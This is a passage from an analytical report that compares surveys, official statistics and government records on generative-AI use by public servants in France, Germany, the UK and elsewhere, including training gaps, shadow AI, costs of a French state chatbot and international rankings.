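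For *Innovation & Generative Künstliche Intelligenz*, Guenduez, Stübi and colleagues (2025) emailed a list of 3,740 named people in leading positions in Swiss federal, cantonal and municipal government between May and August 2024, and 773 (21%) replied. About 36% had never used generative AI at work and another 36% used it rarely. In municipalities, 43% had never used it. Use at home was the best predictor of use at work. The respondents were mostly managers, so the whole workforce probably used it less.

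Surveys of government staff outside Europe have found less AI use than the index found in France. In the New Zealand Public Service Commission's 2025 census of public servants, 33% had ever used AI for work. In the Hoover Institution's survey of twelve American states, a quarter of respondents used generative AI. In the index, about 72% of American public servants had used AI.

The table compares surveys that asked about both any use and regular use.

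| Survey | Who answered | Any use at work | Regular use | Meaning of "regular" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITP, 2026 | French staff already exposed to AI tools | 89% | About 70% | More than twice a week |
| O'Sullivan, 2026 | 130 Scottish public sector staff | 75% (approved tools) | 52% | Weekly or more |
| Acteurs Publics, 2026 | French magazine contacts, mostly grade A | 70% | 23% | Daily |
| Guenduez and colleagues, 2024 | Swiss officials, mostly managers | 64% | 28% | Weekly or more |
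| Craplet and colleagues, 2026 | French civil servants, by quota | 49% | 28% | Daily or "from time to time" |
| New Zealand Public Service Commission, 2025 | New Zealand public servants | 33% | 14% | Not defined |
| Hoover Institution | Civil servants in twelve US states | 25% | About 17% | Weekly or more |

The surveys in this table differ in their dates, samples and questions, so comparing countries across them means little. For example, France leads New Zealand by 56 points or by 16, depending on which French survey is used. The index is at least based on the same questions, asked in every country in the same weeks. The other surveys are often better sources on a single country, but they can't replace the index's ranking.

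One other international study did use a common method. Accenture, a consulting firm that sells services to governments, and the World Governments Summit Organisation, which holds its annual summit in Dubai, surveyed 4,100 frontline public employees and 7,250 residents in 14 countries. According to Africanews, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Singapore were among the strongest performers on the study's AI index. This agrees with the Public Sector AI Adoption Index on Saudi Arabia and Singapore, though the study also rates the summit's host country, the United Arab Emirates, highly.

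The same study found that the share of public employees who feel empowered fell from 87% to 73% in three years, while governments were adopting AI quickly. Pay, workload and politics also changed in that time, so the study doesn't show that AI caused the drop. But the result is some evidence against the idea that AI adoption empowers staff by itself.

### Training, unofficial tools and unclear rules

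The share of staff using AI depends heavily on who was surveyed, but keen and sceptical groups make the same complaints about working conditions.

Training lags behind use in nearly every survey that covers it. In DITP's sample of people already exposed to AI, 31% had training from their employer and 34% had taught themselves. In the Ipsos bva poll, 72% of French civil servants felt insufficiently trained. Even among regular AI users, only 44% felt trained enough, as Craplet and colleagues report. PoliticsHome's *Nearly Half Of Civil Servants Doubt They Will Get Proper Training* (2025) reports that 49% of British civil servants surveyed by the union Prospect doubted they would get the training they needed. Accenture found that 35% of public bodies offered structured training for jobs involving AI.

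AI use among French civil servants rose by ten points in a year in which most of them felt untrained, so a shortage of training hasn't stopped people from starting. The shortage may matter more for what they do next. Half of the Acteurs Publics respondents wanted to practise on real cases after a course, and 43% wanted courses for their own line of work.

Unofficial tools are common even where official ones exist. In DITP's survey, 85% used AI tools from their employer and 55% used chatbots informally, on their own initiative. These figures add up to 140%, so at least 40% used both, which means that at least 40 of every 55 informal users (about 73%) already had a tool from their employer. This weakens the claim that staff turn to unofficial tools because they have nothing else.

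Public servants who use unofficial tools may find the official one worse. Tool quality was the obstacle DITP's respondents named most often (47%). A Scottish council manager told O'Sullivan about using ChatGPT or Claude for general research and wording because they worked better. Replacing a poor assistant with a good one might reduce unofficial use more than giving the poor one to more people.

The number of staff who use unapproved AI tools is uncertain. In Scotland, 21% used personal, unapproved tools for work at least occasionally. For the French inspectorates, Garcia-Gonzalez, El Issami and colleagues (2026) estimate that shadow AI could involve up to 40% of public servants, which would be about four in five of the AI users in the Ipsos bva poll.

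Many staff also don't know the rules. Among DITP's respondents, 54% said their organisation had a charter on AI use, 15% said it had none, and 31% didn't know. In the Global Government Forum survey, 32% thought their organisation gave enough guidance on using generative AI safely, and almost as many disagreed. In the French magazine's survey, 53% named data security as an obstacle and 32% named the lack of a clear strategy.

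Clear rules may reduce the use of unapproved tools less than Public First's advice implies. Among the Scottish respondents who said their rules were clear and well communicated, almost one in five used unapproved tools, compared with 21% of the whole sample. With so few respondents, the survey could have missed a moderate effect, but a large one should have been visible.

Few staff report having a say in how their employers introduce AI. In the British union survey, 29% said their employer had consulted them about AI and 66% wanted more involvement. CFDT found that 25% of French public servants thought their administration worked out changes in advance with the people affected, though that question covered all changes, not just those involving AI.

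DITP's summary says that 38% of respondents had helped prepare the introduction of AI tools, but a later chart puts the share at 62%. The chart probably has its labels the wrong way round, because the lower figure fits the other results. Tedious work had decreased for 66% of those involved, 55% of those not involved, and 59% overall. The two groups average 59% if 38% of respondents were involved, but about 62% if 62% were. The 11-point gap between the two groups suggests that involving staff helps, though managers may have consulted the people who were already keenest on AI.

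## Official statistics and rankings of governments

Official statistics and government rankings don't show France and Germany trailing the way the index does. People in both countries use AI at work slightly more than the EU average, and two international rankings place the French government near the top. But French firms report much less AI use than German firms. None of these sources is a survey of public servants about their own offices, so they are only indirect evidence of whether European governments lag.

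### AI use at work

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, first included questions on AI in its yearly survey of households in 2025. National offices carried out the survey, mostly in the spring, and asked what people had done in the previous three months. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used generative AI.

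Fewer had used it for work: 15.1% in the EU, according to Euronews' *AI use at work in Europe* (2026). Among the large EU economies, France had the highest share at 18.4%, followed by Spain (17.9%), Germany (15.8%) and Italy (8%). Across 33 European countries, the share ranged from 1.3% in Hungary to 35.4% in Norway.

France leads Germany in using generative AI for work because a larger share of people in France use it at all. According to Euronews (2025), 37% of people in France and 32% in Germany used it for any purpose, so about half of the users in each country used it for work. In Norway, 56% used it for any purpose, and about 63% of those users used it for work. Either Norwegian working life makes it easier to use AI on the job, or Norway has more jobs that suit it.

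Aleksandra Przegalińska, a professor at Kozminski University, told Euronews that the differences come from "capability", meaning skills and infrastructure, and "permission", meaning workplace rules and culture. Her explanation is close to Public First's, but it is an expert's interpretation of the figures rather than a test of them.

In Malta, Denmark, the Netherlands, Estonia and Finland, between 25% and 30% of people used generative AI for work, under the same EU rules as Germany. Even if EU law holds AI back, it can't explain such large differences between the countries it covers.

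These figures also qualify the earlier suggestion that including more EU countries would have raised Europe's average in the index. France and Germany are slightly above the EU figure for use at work, so a wider survey might have raised Europe's score for enthusiasm without changing the result for use much.

The survey doesn't cover the UK or any country outside Europe. It can show that France doesn't lag within the EU, but not whether Europe lags behind Singapore or Saudi Arabia.

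### Is there a figure for public servants?

Eurostat breaks its results down by age, education, sex and purpose, but not by employer. A rough comparison for France is still possible. The 18.4% is a share of everyone aged 16 to 74, including students and pensioners. If about 60% of that group has a job, the share of French workers who used generative AI for work is

$$\frac{18.4}{0.60} \approx 31\%$$

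The 60% is an assumption, though a realistic one. In the Ipsos bva poll of April 2025, at about the same time, 39% of French civil servants used AI at work. The questions differed, and the poll asked about AI in general. Many civil servants are also teachers or other graduates, and across the EU 49% of highly educated people used generative AI, against 26% of those with a medium level of education. So the eight-point lead may reflect who works for the French state more than the state as an employer. But there is no sign here that French civil servants used AI less than other French workers.

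Two other European surveys asked workers directly, and their results show that wording and date matter. *Europe's workers value safety, trust and well-being* reports that 12% of workers in Europe used generative AI in their jobs, based on a 2024 survey. The share was over 20% in Sweden, Norway, Switzerland and Finland and below 5% in Italy, Portugal and Greece. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) puts the share of EU workers using AI tools at 30%. AI tools include more than generative AI, which probably explains part of the difference.

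### What firms report

French firms look slow to adopt AI, but how slow depends on the question asked. *The Share of Enterprises Using Artificial Intelligence Tripled Between 2023 and 2025* (Lefebvre, 2026) reports figures from INSEE, the French statistical office. In 2025, 18% of French firms used at least one AI technology, eight percentage points more than in 2024 and close to the EU's 20%. Among French firms with 250 or more employees, the share was 58%.

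The gap is much wider when firms report how heavily they use AI. Banque de France's *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?* (2026) analyses a European Central Bank survey from the last quarter of 2025, which covered 4,968 firms in twelve euro-area countries, 625 of them French. In France, 23% of firms reported moderate or significant AI use, compared with 39% across the euro area, 46% in Germany, 44% in Spain and 27% in Italy. With 625 French firms in the sample, chance would explain only a few points of the 16-point gap with the euro area.

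One possible explanation is that France has more small firms, or more firms in trades where AI is of little use. If so, French firms would match others of the same size in the same line of business. They don't:

| Type of firm | France | Euro area |
|---|---|---|
| 250 or more employees | 22% | 46% |
| Services | 31% | 40% |
| Trade | 18% | 30% |
| Industry | 21% | 28% |
| Construction | 17% | 28% |

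The result for large firms appears to conflict with INSEE's 58%, though they can both be true if many large French firms have an AI system somewhere but don't use it much. The central bank's survey included only 625 French firms of all sizes, so it can't have included many large ones. What counts as "moderate" is also a matter of judgement, so the answering habits that affect the index could affect this survey too.

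Banque de France found no clear reason for the gap. French firms were a little less likely than others to cite a lack of AI skills and a little more likely to cite data, privacy and ethics. They planned to put 7.2% of their investment into AI over the next year, compared with 9.1% in the euro area, which doesn't suggest they are about to catch up.

These figures are quickly going out of date. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of enterprises using AI rose by 17 percentage points in a year. Definitions also vary. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) gives a figure about twice the EU's 20% for 2025, but it counts algorithmic management (software that directs or monitors workers) together with AI.

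### A French problem or a government problem?

Among employers, France seems to trail Germany by more in the private sector than in the public sector. Half as many French firms as German ones report moderate or significant use of AI. In the index, 27% of French public servants and 30% of German ones said their organisation had invested in AI tools. If something specific to French government held AI back, the gap should be larger in the public sector. A cause that affects French employers in general, public and private, would fit these results better.

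The evidence on individuals points the other way. French people in general use AI at work more than Germans do, yet more French than German public servants in the index had never used it at work. French government offices may hold back people who would otherwise use AI, or the index's panels may have reached different kinds of public servants in the two countries.

Neither comparison is conclusive, because the questions in each pair differ. Together, the comparisons make it hard to blame the French state alone.

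The most common reason for not using AI in all these groups is seeing no need for it. Lefebvre reports that 71% of French firms that don't use AI saw no use for it. Among EU residents who hadn't used generative AI, 64% said they didn't need it, and only 7% named privacy or security. In the index, 31% of French public servants thought AI could do none of their work. If all of them were among the 45% who had never used it at work, they would make up 69% of that group. French public servants who don't use AI therefore seem no more dismissive of it than firms or the public.

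### The OECD's ranking

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, scores governments from 0 to 1 on its Digital Government Index. In the 2025 edition, France scored 0.80, up 0.13 since 2023 and above the average of 0.70, and the UK scored 0.84, according to the OECD's country notes. Germany has no score because it didn't take part, according to the OECD.

The UK came fourth and France ninth, according to Biometric Update's *South Korea, Australia, Portugal top OECD Digital Government Index for 2025*. Seven of the top ten countries are European, but Romania (0.24) and Croatia (0.35), both EU members, are at the bottom. This range is another reason to be wary of statements about "Europe" as a whole.

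This ranking can't show whether Europe lags behind the countries that lead the index. Saudi Arabia, Singapore, India and South Africa are neither OECD members nor candidates for membership, and the United States didn't take part.

The Digital Government Index isn't mainly about AI, but one component covers governments' AI strategies, oversight bodies, transparency about algorithms, and use of AI in internal work, public services and policymaking. France is one of seven OECD countries that use AI in all three of these areas and in oversight. According to the OECD's chapter on AI, France has everything the component measures, and the UK is also a consistently high performer.

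The scores come from governments' own answers to a questionnaire about central government in 2023 and 2024. The questions are mostly about whether something exists, such as an AI strategy. Of 36 OECD countries, 35 reported using AI in at least one area, which they could do however few officials were involved. Only ten countries had measured any impact of their AI systems.

### The readiness ranking

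The consultancy Oxford Insights ranks 195 governments in its Government AI Readiness Index, including all ten countries in Public First's survey. In the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) place France second, the UK third and Germany sixth. The ranking combines 69 measures under six pillars, one of which, Public Sector Adoption, sounds close to what Public First set out to measure.

| Country | Rank in the index (of 10) | Readiness rank (of 195) | Public Sector Adoption score (0–100) |
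|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 15 | 89 |
| Singapore | 2= | 7 | 93 |
| India | 2= | 27 | 79 |
| South Africa | 4 | 65 | 65 |
| Brazil | 5 | 22 | 95 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 3 | 69 |
| United States | 7 | 1 | 93 |
| Germany | 8 | 6 | 83 |
| Japan | 9 | 14 | 73 |
| France | 10 | 2 | 97 |

The two rankings are in roughly opposite order, with a rank correlation of about −0.6 (−1 would mean exactly reversed). The correlation between the index and the Public Sector Adoption scores is about −0.2, which is effectively no relationship with ten countries. France has the highest adoption score of the ten and the third-highest in the world, after Estonia and the United Arab Emirates.

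Much of the readiness ranking measures conditions in a country as a whole rather than in its government offices. France also ranks third in the world for AI infrastructure, such as computing power and data, and second for resilience, which covers how a government manages the social and economic risks of AI. A country could excel at both even if its government clerks had no approved chatbot. In 2025, Iida and colleagues deliberately changed the ranking's focus from how ready a government was to use AI in public services to how well it can harness AI to benefit the public.

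The adoption pillar is narrower. It covers whether policy encourages public bodies to test AI and whether they expand the uses that work, and it counts a government's ability to deliver services online as evidence of adoption. It doesn't measure how many staff use AI, so a country with an excellent online tax return system could score well even if few of its tax officials used AI.

The UK's adoption score is slightly lower than Albania's, though Albania ranks 85th overall and the UK ranks fourth on the OECD's index of digital government. Perhaps British services are weak in the specific ways that the adoption pillar measures, but the scores are a poor guide to which government uses AI more.

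The order near the top is also fragile. The version first published in December 2025 ranked the UK second, France third and Germany fifth, according to the bank Credit Libanais. Oxford Insights found errors and issued corrected scores in January 2026, which raised France's score by 3.5 points and moved it ahead of the UK.

### Counting projects and contracts

Lists of government AI projects are hard to compare because they are compiled in different ways. The European Commission's observatory, Public Sector Tech Watch, tracks more than 200 cases involving generative AI in European public administrations, according to the Joint Research Centre's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026). In the United States, federal agencies must publish inventories of their own AI uses. A list that agencies must fill in will normally be longer than one that researchers compile from cases they hear about,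 so comparing the two totals would mostly show differences in reporting methods.

Even a complete list would treat very different projects alike. The chatbot that France has promised to about a million state employees would count as one project, and so would a trial with ten users in a town hall. Agencies can also divide one system into several entries or describe ordinary software as AI. Outsiders can rarely check the entries, since only six of 36 OECD countries have an open register of the algorithms they use, according to the OECD.

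Lists of projects also leave out shadow AI, which the Joint Research Centre found to be common when it conducted 31 interviews in eight administrations. A country with few listed projects could still have many officials using chatbots without formal approval.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the total value of European public contracts for AI between 2013 and 2024 at about $3.7 billion. The UK accounted for $1.6 billion, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. That is roughly $23 per person in the UK, $6 in Germany and $5 in France.

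Of the measures here, only this one puts the three countries in the same order as the index. Three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so the match could easily be a coincidence. The United States committed about $20.4 billion in contracts and grants over the same years but scored two points below the UK in the index. Contract totals also omit systems that a government builds with its own staff, so they would understate the efforts of a government that prefers to build its own.

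### France, Germany and the UK on each measure

| Measure | Source | France | Germany | UK | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 16–74 using generative AI for work, 2025 | Euronews | 18.4% | 15.8% | Not covered | EU 15.1% |
| Firms using any AI technology, 2025 | Lefebvre | 18% | No figure | Not covered | EU 20% |
| Firms with moderate or significant AI use, late 2025 | Banque de France | 23% | 46% | Not covered | Euro area 39% |
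| Digital Government Index, 2025 (0–1) | OECD | 0.80 | Did not take part | 0.84 | OECD 0.70 |
| Open data index, 2025 (0–1) | OECD | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.50 | OECD 0.53 |
| AI readiness rank, 2025 | Iida and colleagues | 2nd | 6th | 3rd | Of 195 |
| Public Sector Adoption score, 2025 (0–100) | Iida and colleagues | 97 | 83 | 69 | United States 93 |
| Public AI contracts, 2013–2024 | Stanford HAI | $320m | $505m | $1.6bn | Europe $3.7bn |
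| The index, 2026 (0–100) | Public First | 42 | 44 | 47 | Ten-country average 51 |

France has the most uneven record of the three. It ranks first in the OECD on open data, which governments publish for anyone to reuse, but last of ten countries in the index. Germany is below average on open data and in the index but well above average on AI use by firms.

### Why strategy and staff experience diverge

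Training is the clearest example of how a government can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. The OECD records whether a country has AI training programmes for public servants, and 32 of 36 countries do. France offers a general course to its whole public service through the online platform MENTOR, but in the index, 66% of French respondents had received no AI training. Both findings can be accurate, because a course can exist without most staff having taken or even heard of it.

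The same applies to rules and tools. A government can report that it has guidance if it has one national charter, but the charter doesn't help a school secretary who has never seen it. Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* describes this as a general weakness of governments, which tend to be better at setting direction than at building their plans into daily work.

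The two kinds of measure also cover different levels of government. The OECD's AI component assesses central government, whereas more than half of the index's respondents worked for local or regional government. A French ministry can have a strategy, an ethics committee and a team of engineers long before any of this reaches a town hall.

Delay may explain some of the gap. The OECD's data end in December 2024, almost a year before Public First's survey, which may not have been long enough for French staff to feel the effects of what their government reported. If delay is the main reason, French staff should report better conditions in later surveys. AI use among French civil servants rose ten points between April 2025 and April 2026, which fits this explanation, although use was rising in most places.

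South Africa has the opposite profile, which delay can't explain. Iida and colleagues give it 43 out of 100 for policy capacity, the lowest of the ten countries, yet it came fourth in the index. Its public servants seem to have a fairly good opinion of AI at work, even without much of a national plan for it. Enthusiasm, the country's highest indicator score, probably accounts for a good part of its ranking.

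Each kind of measure also has its own bias. Officials who fill in questionnaires for international rankings have a reason to count everything their government has done. Staff who answer surveys can report only what they have noticed. Figures on how many staff have an approved tool and how often they open it would avoid both problems.

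## What the three governments have put into use

When Public First surveyed French public servants in late 2025, few of them could have had an official general-purpose AI tool. Government records support that part of the French result well. They provide much less evidence about the ranking, because the German and British records are older or sparser, and there is no common count of how many staff in each country have an approved tool.

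France has the fullest record. In September 2025 the prime minister's office asked three state inspectorates, for finance, social affairs and administration, how far AI could raise the productivity of public services. Their report is dated 3 April 2026. The request came before the index's survey, so the inspectors weren't responding to the ranking.

### France's many projects

IGAS reports that DINUM, the French state's digital directorate, has listed 141 AI products in 80 government units. The list is incomplete and includes both early tests and finished systems. Fifty-one percent of the products date from 2024 or 2025.

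The inspectors also asked nine ministries for their own counts, which ranged from 0 to 74 tools at the proof-of-concept stage (a small test of whether an idea works) and from 1 to 15 in actual use. The summary of the inspectors' report mentions only the range from 0 to 74 and calls these "projects carried out", which makes the ministry with 74 look much better equipped than it was.

Many of these tools each serve a single profession. The interior ministry's Parole transcribes interviews with child victims, so officers can concentrate on the child. French customs is developing an algorithm to look for illicit goods in scans of postal parcels. Such tools may be very useful, but most public servants will never come across them.

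General assistants, which draft, summarise and translate, could reach far more people. Several French public employers built their own. The armed forces ministry has GenIAl, the interior ministry has MIrAI, the ministry for ecological transition has a portal called PIAG, and France Travail, the public employment service, has ChatFT. The national old-age insurance fund uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat instead, and about 9,000 of its staff have adopted it. French officials' access to an approved assistant in 2025 therefore depended largely on which employer they worked for.

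In May 2024 the French government announced that a chatbot called Albert would become the standard tool for all public sector staff, but this never happened. Its successor, the AI Assistant, began as a trial with 10,000 users in eight ministries, mostly in central government. DITP's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) dates the trial from December 2025 to June 2026. Public First finished its survey on 5 December, so hardly any of its respondents could have used the tool. The French state employs 2.6 million people, according to Maddyness, so the trial covered about 0.4% of them.

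France Travail, the main exception to this slow start, had 27 AI tools in use and 41 in testing in early 2026. It began building its own AI systems in a programme that ran from 2019 to 2022, and it published a charter on AI in April 2022. Senior managers are in charge of its AI strategy. In employment services at least, France was ahead of most other rich countries. The inspectors cite an OECD comparison from June 2024, in which half of public employment services had at least one AI system and nearly a third, including France's, had several.

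### Where the 40% comes from

The inspectors write that shadow AI "could affect up to 40% of public officials". A footnote attributes the figure to a September 2025 study by SNDGCT, the union of senior managers in French local government, and applies it only to local authority staff. The inspectors extended it to the whole public service without giving a reason.

The wording also differs between languages. In the French summary, Garcia-Gonzalez and colleagues describe staff who use AI "de façon clandestine" (secretly), while the English version refers to staff who use it "without permission". Someone whose town hall has no AI rules might use a chatbot openly and still lack permission, so the two phrases could apply to very different numbers of people.

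SNDGCT's *Le déploiement de l'IA* (November 2025) is based on answers from about sixty members and doesn't contain the 40% figure or any other share of local staff who use AI secretly. The members are senior managers, who can't easily count what their staff hide from them. The note's figures on hidden use come from the Melbourne-KPMG survey and describe employees in general. Somebody may have presented the 40% at SNDGCT's AI workshop in September 2025, but this is a guess.

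So the 40% figure has no traceable source, even for local government. But the practice is common. Of the AI-exposed staff DITP surveyed, 55% used tools outside the official framework. SNDGCT's members also reported that local staff mostly use AI tools hosted outside the EU, often with little control by their employer.

### Scattered projects and small budgets

The inspectors' main criticism is that each French ministry decides on, develops and runs its own AI projects. DINUM writes technical guidelines and offers some shared services, and DITP promotes AI as a way to improve public services, but no body coordinates the two directorates and the ministries' plans. As a result, several ministries have built similar assistants.

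Responsibilities are unclear inside the ministries too. Digital departments do most of the work on AI, while senior managers often don't decide which projects matter most, which risks to accept or what to do with any time saved. The inspectors think this makes AI look optional. In the companies they consider most advanced, the chief executive's team sets the priorities.

The way ministries pay for AI adds to the problem. Most of the money comes from innovation or modernisation budgets, which suit projects with an end date. But hosting, licences, computing and maintenance cost money for as long as people use an AI tool. A test can therefore succeed technically and still end because no department has a budget for running the tool.

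This difficulty isn't specific to France. The inspectors cite estimates that 70% to 95% of AI proofs of concept, in companies as well as governments, never go into regular use. They point out that organisations aren't very selective about these tests because the tests cost little to start. The high failure rate is therefore less worrying than it sounds, provided that the successful tests get money to continue.

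French spending has been low. Between 2023 and 2025, DINUM committed €8.7 million to AI in central government, and ministries reported spending another €26.2 million, not counting the defence ministry's AI agency. The total of €34.9 million is about €13 per state employee over three years. France Travail spent €18.7 million, more than half as much as DINUM and the ministries combined.

Yet a general assistant needn't cost much. According to the inspectors, the trial contract costs about €300,000 a year and pays for eight graphics processors, enough for 10,000 active users. Only about one in ten people with access use the tool actively, so the same contract could cover nearly 100,000 staff at about €3 each per year. The inspectors estimate that covering one to two million staff would cost around €3 million a year. At €3 each, that amount would cover one million staff, and covering two million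 would cost €6 million unless the supplier, the French company Mistral AI, lowered its price.

These estimates depend heavily on how many people use the assistant. If half of a million staff were active users rather than a tenth, the cost would rise to about €15 million a year:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5 \times \frac{€300{,}000}{10{,}000} = €15\text{ million}$$

Training, security and technical support would cost extra, but these are still small sums for a state with 2.6 million employees. The price of the software is unlikely to be the main reason most French officials had no approved assistant in 2025. The separate projects and missing decisions that the inspectors described are a better explanation.

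### Why government trails business

The inspectors think government should be able to use AI more than many businesses can, because much of its work is processing applications, checking documents and drafting legal texts. They think tight budgets, old computer systems and limited freedom to reorganise hold it back. A company can drop a product and move its staff elsewhere, but a benefits agency can't stop paying benefits while it rebuilds its systems.

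Sensitive data makes AI more expensive, because cloud services with SecNumCloud, a French security certificate, often cost 20% to 40% more than those without it. Public bodies also struggle to hire specialists, because the pay gap with the private sector can reach 40% to 60% for experienced people.

Businesses also have a stronger motive. The most advanced companies told the inspectors that the main risk was losing ground to competitors by failing to adopt AI. A tax office has no competitors, but it can do a lot of harm if a system fails. Australia's automated debt recovery system, Robodebt, issued thousands of unfounded claims before it was ruled unlawful. Spain had to take its MeQA system offline within hours because it made repeated errors about the authorisation of medicines.

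These failures are good reasons to be careful with systems that make decisions about people or give them medical information, but weaker reasons not to give officials a secure assistant for drafting letters, as long as someone checks them.

The comparison with business also needs care because the inspectors looked mainly at large companies. In official French statistics, large firms were about three times as likely to use AI as firms in general. Large companies are a fair comparison for a ministry, but a village town hall has more in common with a small firm.

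### The inspectors' first proposal and the €655 million

The inspectors' first proposal is to give every public official a secure general-purpose AI tool, with each department setting the rules for its use. They found that the state had no policy on whether staff could use commercial AI tools on work devices, although most public bodies had adopted or were writing their own guidelines. The state wouldn't have to build the new tools entirely itself, but they would have to be reliable and keep data safe.

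Other proposals deal with the lack of coordination. The inspectors want each part of government to keep a map of its AI projects, so that officials can find an existing tool before they commission another. They also want shared tools for procurement, legal work and human resources, and a multi-year plan for sharing processors and hosting.

About ten weeks later, on 16 June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced €655 million for AI and a common chatbot for all state services (Landauro, 2026, *France to invest €655 million in AI, set up common chatbot*). The chatbot comes close to the inspectors' first proposal, at least for the state's own staff.

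News reports disagree about what the €655 million is for. According to *French government announces €655m AI investment for public services* in National Technology News, it will pay for AI in public services, healthcare and government departments. Maddyness reports that it comes from France 2030, a public investment programme, and will support computing capacity, research, technology companies and strategic industries. In a written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, the member of parliament Valentin also places the money under France 2030.

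The second account is more convincing because it names the programme and is consistent with the parliamentary question. Most of the money is therefore probably industrial policy rather than spending on tools for public servants, and the chatbot is a separate promise. The inspectors' estimate of €3 million a year for a general assistant would be less than 0.5% of the €655 million.

Reports also differ on who will get the chatbot. National Technology News reports that all civil servants will, while Maddyness reports that about one million of the state's 2.6 million staff will. The inspectors' cost estimate covers one million users without teachers and two million with them. If the government made the same distinction, Maddyness's one million would be state employees other than teachers.

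A chatbot for a million people would serve less than a fifth of France's public officials. The inspectors' figures imply that there are about 5.7 million, including those in local government and public hospitals. The promise doesn't cover local or regional government, where most of the index's respondents worked.

Lecornu also announced that the justice and interior ministries would be the first to receive AI tools that the armed forces ministry had developed for sensitive information. A health assistant for the public was due by the end of 2026. Two days after the announcement, the government opened talks with unions and public employers on a framework agreement for AI, according to *Déploiement et utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle dans la fonction publique* (2026) by DGAFP, the directorate in charge of the civil service. The talks cover state, local and hospital staff, so they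 could eventually affect more people than the chatbot does.

### French local government

Large French local authorities are much more likely to have tried AI than small ones. Observatoire Data Publica surveyed 292 local public bodies from May to July 2025 for *Les collectivités territoriales, la donnée et l’IA* (2025). Among authorities with more than 3,500 inhabitants, 49% had launched at least one AI project. The share was 90% for metropolitan areas and 85% for regions, but these two percentages are based on small numbers because France has few of either. Among municipalities with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants, 73% had never tried AI and had no plans to do so in 2026.

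A city needs only one chatbot for questions about rubbish collection to count among the 49%. This may be why only 27% of the index's French respondents knew of an investment in AI tools, although the two surveys covered different bodies.

About half of the authorities in SNDGCT's survey hadn't started any organised work on AI. Where they had, about half of the projects involved writing or formatting documents, and just over a tenth dealt with the public. Managers most often named lack of money and time as obstacles. The survey had about sixty answers from a union's own members, so it is better evidence of what managers worry about than of how common each use is.

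Small towns can avoid some of these costs by working together. In January 2025, twelve municipalities around the Gulf of Saint-Tropez, with about 58,000 inhabitants in total, held a joint seminar for more than 300 staff. They then agreed on a common charter, so none had to write its own rules from scratch, and on four uses to start with: drafting, meeting minutes, document summaries and graphics. The inspectors found this kind of sharing missing between ministries.

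### Germany

The German federal government has a shared AI platform called Kipitz. IGAS describes it as a portal of applications that create, summarise, categorise, translate and rephrase texts. Departments can add their own document collections and connect the platform to their computer systems. In principle, this puts German federal staff ahead of French staff, whose shared assistant was still being trialled in April 2026.

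But a federal platform doesn't help most German public servants unless states and municipalities can use it too. Only about a quarter of the index's German respondents worked for national government. The sixteen states run their own administrations, and municipalities choose many of their own tools. Germany has had a separate federal ministry for digital affairs since May 2025, but it doesn't manage state or municipal offices.

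Some German states have built their own assistants. Baden-Württemberg's F13 summarises long texts, drafts documents from notes and answers questions about files that officials upload, according to the OECD's review of AI in Germany. Many other local projects serve residents rather than staff. Heidelberg and Heidenheim have chatbots, and Bavaria has one that answers questions about 2,800 services.

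The OECD's review of Germany uses evidence up to early 2024, so it describes the background to the index rather than the current position. It found that government databases were poorly connected, partly because of the federal structure, and that public services were less digital than in comparable countries. An advisory centre for AI in public administration had started late, and it was unclear which decisions belonged to the interior ministry and which to other ministries. The OECD advised federal bodies, states and cities to cooperate more closely. The French inspectors gave much the same advice in France, which is far more centralised.

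In 2022, after questions from the opposition in parliament, the German government published a list of nearly 80 current and planned AI uses in more than 35 federal bodies. Officials then told the OECD that they were developing a permanent register and expected a basic version in the first half of 2024. The German total can't be compared with France's 141 products because it includes planned uses and the lists are years apart.

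Federal AI projects in Germany had a budget of €193 million by 2023, more than five times what DINUM and the French ministries spent between 2023 and 2025. Some of the difference arises because the German total includes scientific research and civil security, while the French total leaves out the defence AI agency. But the gap is large enough to suggest that Germany spent more, even though its index score is only two points higher.

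The German software company SAP and OpenAI planned to launch a commercial AI service for Germany's public sector in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI for Germany to modernise public sector with AI*. The service would put OpenAI's technology into the software that public bodies already use, for example to manage records and analyse data. If it works as planned, it would address the problem behind Germany's lowest score, 37 for embedding.

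Germany's planned service would run on SAP's Delos Cloud, which uses Microsoft technology. Although SAP would run the cloud, the plan would make German offices more dependent on two American companies. France has chosen a different approach. "We cannot rely on tools developed by foreign powers," Lecornu said in June. But the German plan would give staff access to some of the strongest models available, and French staff named poor tool quality most often as an obstacle in DITP's survey.

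### The United Kingdom

The British government has built a set of AI tools called Humphrey, which it was still rolling out when the French inspectors wrote about it. Minute transcribes and summarises meetings, and local authorities use it in their planning work. Consult uses OpenAI's technology to analyse and summarise responses to public consultations. The set also includes Extract, the planning tool that runs on Google's Gemini.

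Each of these tools does a particular job, and several of the jobs are common across government. This approach falls between giving everyone one general assistant and giving each ministry separate systems. It also fits the mostly basic uses that British respondents reported to Public First.

Official figures on how widely British public bodies use AI are older than the index. The National Audit Office's 2024 survey found that 37% of government bodies had deployed AI, typically for one or two uses, and 70% were testing or planning it, typically for four, according to the University of Exeter's *Government’s approach to realising benefits of AI assessed in new report*. So use was limited but likely to grow, which is consistent with the growth that most British respondents in the index reported.

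The auditors warned that the benefits would depend on a realistic plan for replacing old computer systems and on better skills and data. The French inspectors made the same three points two years later.

The AI Playbook came out in February 2025, before British respondents told Public First that they were unsure of the rules. The civil service's training campaign that year was for civil servants, so it probably did little for staff in local and regional government. Britain does better on openness, and the OECD recommended as a model for Germany the British standard for publishing details of the algorithms that public bodies use.

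### How well the records match the survey

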